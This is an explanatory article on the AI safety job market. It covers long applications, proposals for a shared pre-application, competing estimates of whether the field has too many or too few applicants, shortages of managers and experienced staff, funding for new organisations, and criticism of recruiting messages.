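Employers often want candidates to finish a test in one sitting, so that they aren't comparing one person's three hours of work with another's ten. That is hard on parents and people with jobs. A commenter with a child in preschool suggested letting people ask for an exemption without penalty. Someone else had heard at least two organisations defend long applications on the grounds that if several hundred people spend an hour writing about AI safety, more people end up thinking about it. Ávila hadn't considered this and thought it was a point in favour of such questions. But it is a strange reason to ask job applicants for this work unless the employer states it on the form.

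In 2026, a participant in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* proposed accepting only a fixed number of applications, such as the first 70. Her supporters argued that the best applicants in a smaller group would be almost as good, and that far fewer people would waste their time. But this limit favors people who check job boards every day, and an employer looking for a rare skill might close the round before the right person saw it.

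The most ambitious idea came from one of Ávila's readers, who suggested an "AI Safety Common Pre-Application" for programmes that accept only 3% to 5% of applicants. People would fill in one form, and organisations would use it to reject those who had no realistic chance before asking anyone for more work. BERI, another organisation on Ávila's list of rejections, said it had already been discussing something like this.

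BERI's representative said it's very difficult to write one form that several organisations would find useful and could fit into their own procedures. Another commenter found that most hiring managers liked the idea, but some worried about losing the long application as a signal of who really wants the job. Ávila doubted that the signal was worth much, since even motivated people have to apply to a dozen places. Ávila also worried that a badly chosen set of questions would hurt the same people everywhere, and didn't want one poor work test to follow them from employer to employer.

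One commenter proposed that organisations try the shared form alongside their normal process for one cycle, pay applicants for the extra work, and check whether the form would have screened out anyone they accepted. In 2026, *New talent is coming to AI safety* still sought examples to copy. One interviewee suggested the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship, which gave graduates in every subject the same national assessment and let those who passed apply to any federal agency. Those agencies all belonged to one government, whereas AI safety organisations are separate and would first have to agree on what to test.

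## Do the accounts show too many applicants or too few?

Suppose 100 AI safety jobs are open, and 500 people each apply to 20 of them. That makes 10,000 applications, or 100 per job. Once employers have filled all 100 jobs, 99% of the applications have failed, even though there were only five people per job. If the same 500 people each send 40 applications the next year, and there are again 100 jobs, each job draws 200 applications and the failure rate rises to 99.5%.

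Long runs of rejection don't mean much in this example either. If the 500 are equally good, each has a one in five chance of getting a job, so a good candidate who applies for 20 will normally be rejected from all of them.

Now suppose that 30 of the 100 jobs need an experienced manager and only ten of the 500 people qualify. Those ten get jobs, and 20 management jobs stay empty. The other 490 people compete for the remaining 70 jobs, seven to a job, and 420 of them end up without one. Applicants can therefore complain that there are too many applicants while employers complain that there are too few.

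Real counts also include many careless applications. One reader of *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* was sure that at least 800 of the 1,200 or so applications for a job at Open Philanthropy were worthless, because some people paste the same answers everywhere or use websites that apply for them. The reader offered no evidence, but Prometheus, in *Prometheus's Shortform*, similarly recalled briefly running an AI start-up that got more than 300 applicants for each job without advertising any of them. Recruiters interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* described CVs that matched the advertisement too closely to be genuine, and applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs.

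Even without these applications, a serious candidate can still face a lot of competition. If 800 of the 1,200 applications were worthless, the candidate had about 400 rivals.

Bella, the hiring manager at 80,000 Hours, instead estimated the number of job seekers per job. When Ball posted in July 2025, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 715 jobs across all causes, and Bella guessed that 5,000 to 10,000 people consider themselves effective altruists. If a tenth of them were looking for work, there would be roughly one person per job. Ball replied that employers also get plenty of applicants from outside the movement, and asked whether any paid job on the board drew very few applications. Bella didn't know, because the employers have those numbers.

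### The case for a surplus

Marius Hobbhahn argued in a September 2023 post that AI safety was wasting a lot of talent. His new organisation, Apollo Research, was hiring, and he thought its applicants alone could staff a handful of other organisations. The established labs had rejected people he thought somebody should clearly hire, and he knew of others who couldn't even get onto a training programme.

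Hobbhahn's best guess was that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The low figure covers people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting. The high one adds people who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. So the size of the surplus depends heavily on how much training an employer is willing to give. He said that he had no solid method, couldn't publish the numbers behind the guess, and was biased as a new founder.

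Some employers still had too many good applicants in 2026. In *A plea to the laid off from an ex Googler*, published that May, Jen Baik, a community organiser in San Francisco, urged laid-off tech workers to consider AI safety. One person replied that their organisation had just had very many qualified candidates and had turned down people with both exceptional talent and exceptional persistence.

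The main evidence against a surplus of beginners is that most fellows seem to find work. Besides the 80% that MATS reports for its alumni, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a tally by Chris Clay of several technical and governance programmes, which also came to around 80%. Clay gave several reasons not to rely on this tally. According to the review, the true share for all advanced fellowships is unlikely to be much higher and may well be lower, especially for short or remote programmes and those that admit people with little commitment to AI safety.

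People can also count as "working on AI safety" without having a permanent job. In 2023 Hobbhahn wrote that he wanted at least half of MATS participants to be hired straight after the programme, and that the field wasn't even close to that. Both claims can be true if many alumni spent a while on grants or further training first.

An 80% rate would be hard to maintain in any case. If the review's forecast for 2026 is right, 80% of fellows would be 1,600 to 2,000 people, and the field would have to more than double in about a year to employ them all. Some fellows will return to university or do a second fellowship, and the forecast may count a few people twice, but earlier alumni had a much easier job market.

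The review also reports that many fellowships reject nearly everyone who applies, yet admit fewer people than they have room for, so a surplus of applicants doesn't explain everything. Either the organisers can't find enough suitable people among thousands of applicants, or their standards are higher than they need to be.

### Are experienced people scarce?

Employers usually describe experienced people when they say whom they can't find. The employers and funders whom MATS Research interviewed wanted people who could work with little supervision and, ideally, supervise others. They had the most trouble finding people with "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and judge how much to take on without constant guidance. In policy, they wanted people who had worked in government and knew how decisions get made there.

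These are impressions from conversations, and MATS doesn't present them as statistics. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reached a similar conclusion from fewer interviews, including some about communications jobs. Both organisations train people for the field, so they have some stake in employers' needs, but neither has an obvious reason to exaggerate employers' preference for experienced people over beginners.

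Job advertisements give a little support. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* covers 69 AI safety jobs, with data taken directly from organisations' recruitment systems. Only 11 of the jobs state a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum among those 11 is four years.

The shortage seems worse outside research. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an event notice, says a research job gets dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs often get only a few. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, generalist openings may attract hundreds of people, but almost none meet the employer's expectations. Senior operations staff are especially hard to find because employers want both experience and commitment to the mission, but most candidates are either committed juniors or experienced people who don't much care about AI risk. Fellowships do little to help because, according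 to *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, someone established in a career can't reasonably quit for a three-month placement with no job at the end.

Readvertised jobs would be better evidence than employers' opinions, since an employer who advertises twice has probably failed to hire the first time. Lauren, from the careers organisation for animal advocates, gave figures on readvertising in Ball's thread. Her organisation published about 3,000 jobs from 2021 to 2024 and classed about 380 of them as high-impact. Employers readvertised 18% of the high-impact jobs and 2.5% of the rest, so high-impact jobs made up about an eighth of all the jobs published and about half of those readvertised.

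Part of this gap comes from the definition. A job's classification depended on who funded the employer and whether the job needed skills already known to be scarce, so one would expect a higher rate. Some employers may also have readvertised because their chosen candidate declined. Lauren agreed with Ball that animal advocacy had more talented people than high-impact jobs, which is why her organisation had begun to recommend donating and policy work as well.

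AI safety employers may readvertise more or less often than this. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives no figure, and *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that posts stay unfilled for months but doesn't give the number of such posts.

A post can also stay empty when someone could have filled it. Some people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had met employers who openly preferred a vacancy to the risk of a bad hire. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial. Respondents to Moss and Sleegers's survey, however, thought that hiring a second-choice candidate kept about two-thirds of the value of filling a post. An employer who believes that should be reluctant to leave a post empty for long.

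Employers may also fail to recognise applicants' experience. Three organisations in the same article said they had trouble judging credentials from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side described questions about an applicant's values, such as which events they had attended, that really tested familiarity with the community. One reader of the article had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government, and several people had told them that former government employees are too rigid for AI safety. Yet MATS's interviewees said policy candidates lacked government experience.

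So the shortage of experienced people is probably real, but smaller than employers' accounts suggest. Some of the missing candidates have already applied.

### Managers and new organisations

Employers ask for experience partly because they are short of managers. According to MATS Research, a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops, even if the organisation has money to hire more. An employer with nobody free to train a newcomer looks for someone who doesn't need training, so a job that a promising graduate could have grown into goes to an experienced candidate or stays empty.

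Suppose that, in the invented example, each manager hired allows an organisation to take on three juniors. Twenty more qualified managers would then fill the 20 empty posts and make room for 60 juniors, while 20 more graduates would only add to the number of people waiting for jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* makes the similar point that hiring one good head of operations may let an organisation hire several more researchers.

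However, MATS found that some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people but couldn't because of internal headcount limits.

Hobbhahn's solution in 2023 was to start more organisations. He estimated that 100 to 500 people were working full time on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The Manhattan Project had about 130,000 people and the Apollo programme about 400,000. If alignment is as hard as those projects, the field would have to grow roughly a thousandfold.

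Over 15 years, that means growing tenfold every five years. But Hobbhahn thought transformative AI could arrive by 2033 and wanted much of the growth to happen before then, so he preferred tenfold every two years. He thought existing organisations could manage tenfold growth in about four years but not in two. He called this part of the argument speculative. It also depends on a loose comparison, since neither project was mainly a research community of the kind he wanted to expand. The case for new organisations doesn't need numbers this large, only capable people who would otherwise do no safety work. If most of a new group's staff are such people, little is lost when the group fails, and they can apply elsewhere with more experience.

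New organisations also need leaders to choose and supervise the research, and existing organisations lack such people. Hobbhahn answered that every senior researcher was once a junior one, and that a new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work while its leaders learned. He also thought that many good mentors at large labs did little mentoring, partly because their teams grew slowly.

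This is a reasonable plan for producing leaders over several years, but it won't produce many in the short term. If an experienced researcher leaves a lab to found a new group, the lab also loses a supervisor. One reader suspected that most people able to found an organisation would do more good as managers in an existing one. Hobbhahn replied that it depends on whether the existing organisation would let them build a team and wants to pursue their ideas.

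Founders also have to persuade someone to fund them. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy responded that people who started an organisation after reading Hobbhahn's post wouldn't necessarily find it easy to raise money there. She was then the only person there who worked mainly on grants for technical research. Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's training, because new groups with young founders often ran into complications. A rejected applicant who decides to become a founder may therefore have to go through another selection process. People interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had much the same complaints about grant applications as about job applications.

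Funders' teams have grown since then. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled. But it says grantmakers are still so short of time that they miss promising opportunities. It found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders. There may be enough founders but too little support for them.

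*AI safety undervalues founders* is more critical of the field's past choices. It describes an influential 2022 memo that argued against recruiting many people because they would dilute the field's quality. The leading AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution. Training programmes and incubators, which help founders set up organisations, arrived late and still have less prestige than the research groups they helped create. The companies' growth shows that an organisation can take on many people quickly without first finding a perfect match for every job. It doesn't show that charities could have kept pace, because the companies had customers and investors to pay for their managers.

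### Is the recruiting message misleading?

In the February 2026 thread *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, people argued partly about whether organisations that can't absorb more people should be asking for them. Barnes, the job board manager, said strong applicants fail both because management capacity is limited and because many have great credentials but lack the particular skills, or the knowledge of AI safety or effective altruism, that a job requires.

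Nicolae answered that this is how any crowded job market works. An employer with 300 good applicants picks the one who needs the least training. When demand for tech workers jumped during the pandemic, companies hired quickly and trained people who weren't a perfect fit, and Nicolae expected the same from organisations that believe they have five or ten years to deal with an urgent problem. Nicolae added that if these organisations lack managers, funders should be paying for more managers and better training.

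Nicolae's point about managers is hard to dispute, since it follows from Barnes's own explanation. The comparison with tech companies is weaker. Many of them laid off large numbers of staff in 2022 and 2023, and a few bad hires do more harm to a charity with ten employees than to a company with thousands. Another participant made the same point about Google, which had almost 50,000 employees in 2013 and could take more risk on any one person.

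One critic compared the recruiting message to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The critic said that people who drove across town won't feel better on hearing that the tacos are delicious. The critic wanted recruiters to keep advertising but to mention how few jobs there are. Someone else added that applicants also have to explain why they want the job, in slightly different words each time.

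The comparison is a little unfair to 80,000 Hours, which advertises other organisations' jobs and doesn't decide how many there are. It is also too generous to employers in one way. Unlike a restaurant, which gains nothing from the customers it turns away, an employer benefits from having many applicants because it can choose the best one, while the applicants bear much of the burden.

A more honest message might also discourage the wrong people, as Bella feared stricter job advertisements would. But one participant, who had small children, a demanding job and no degree from a top college, saw no point in applying if recent graduates of elite colleges could fill all the posts. This person accepted that this might be true, but wanted to be told if it was.

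In a 2026 EA Forum post, a career coach similarly complained that AI safety organisations say they desperately need people and then reject most of those who come forward. The coach, who had once worked at Google, said that Google presents itself as an attractive place to work and invites applications without claiming to be desperate for staff, so the people it rejects don't feel misled. The coach had worked with more than 70 people trying to enter AI safety and often had to help them cope with the disappointment.

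Google DeepMind's safety team does use this kind of language, however. It wrote in a recruitment post that "by far our biggest resource bottleneck is people". That may well be true, but readers can't tell from it which people the team needs. Rohin Shah, who works on safety there, was more specific in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He said the hard part was now getting obviously useful measures adopted inside a complicated organisation, rather than working out the ideal approach, so besides researchers the team needed people who could get such measures adopted. A reader can compare that description with their own experience before spending hours on an application.

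In an appeal to laid-off tech workers, Baik wrote that people with five to ten years in tech were qualified for a lot of what the field needs, but advised readers to carry on with their ordinary job search and treat AI safety as a few extra applications. In another post, Baik wrote that it makes no sense to advise everyone to change careers, especially if there is no job for them to move into.
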